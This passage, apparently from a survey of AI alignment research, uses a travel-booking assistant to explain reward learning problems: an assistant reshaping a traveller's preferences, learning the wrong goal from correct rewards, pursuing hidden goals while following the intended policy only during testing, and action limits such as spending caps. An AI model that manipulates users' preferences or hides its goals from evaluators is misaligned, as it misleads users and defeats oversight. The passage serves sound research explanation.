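Both kinds of research usually rest on the assumption that the true reward stays the same. Suppose the assistant books so many flights that the traveller comes to dislike trains. Its later bookings are excellent by her new preferences, but it helped create those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when people change their minds because they learned something, a system can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. That approach doesn't work for other changes, and it is hard to say which influences on a person's values are legitimate.

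A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the best ticket was always at the top of the list during training. A policy that picks the top ticket would earn full reward in training but fail as soon as the website changed the order. Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental problems because it can happen even if every reward in training was correct.

Knowing what people want also doesn't make a system pursue it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. A model could likewise predict every answer the traveller would give, have no uncertainty left about her reward, and still act on some other goal. By the standards of identification research, the inference would be a success. Robustness research wouldn't solve the problem either, because its guarantees apply to the policy that the developers meant to train, and the system might follow that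 policy only during testing.

UK AISI lists this problem separately, under inner alignment, and asks how hidden goals form during training and how to detect them. Schmidt Sciences asks which training methods change the goals a system pursues and which only improve its behaviour in familiar situations.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the Alignment Project: designing systems that do not attempt harmful actions, and stopping such actions even if a system attempts them. Limits on what a system can do, such as a cap on the travel assistant's spending, could work whatever the system's goals are. Developers would still have to specify which actions to block, but setting a rule against spending more than €500 without approval requires far less information about the traveller than working out the exact value of her time.
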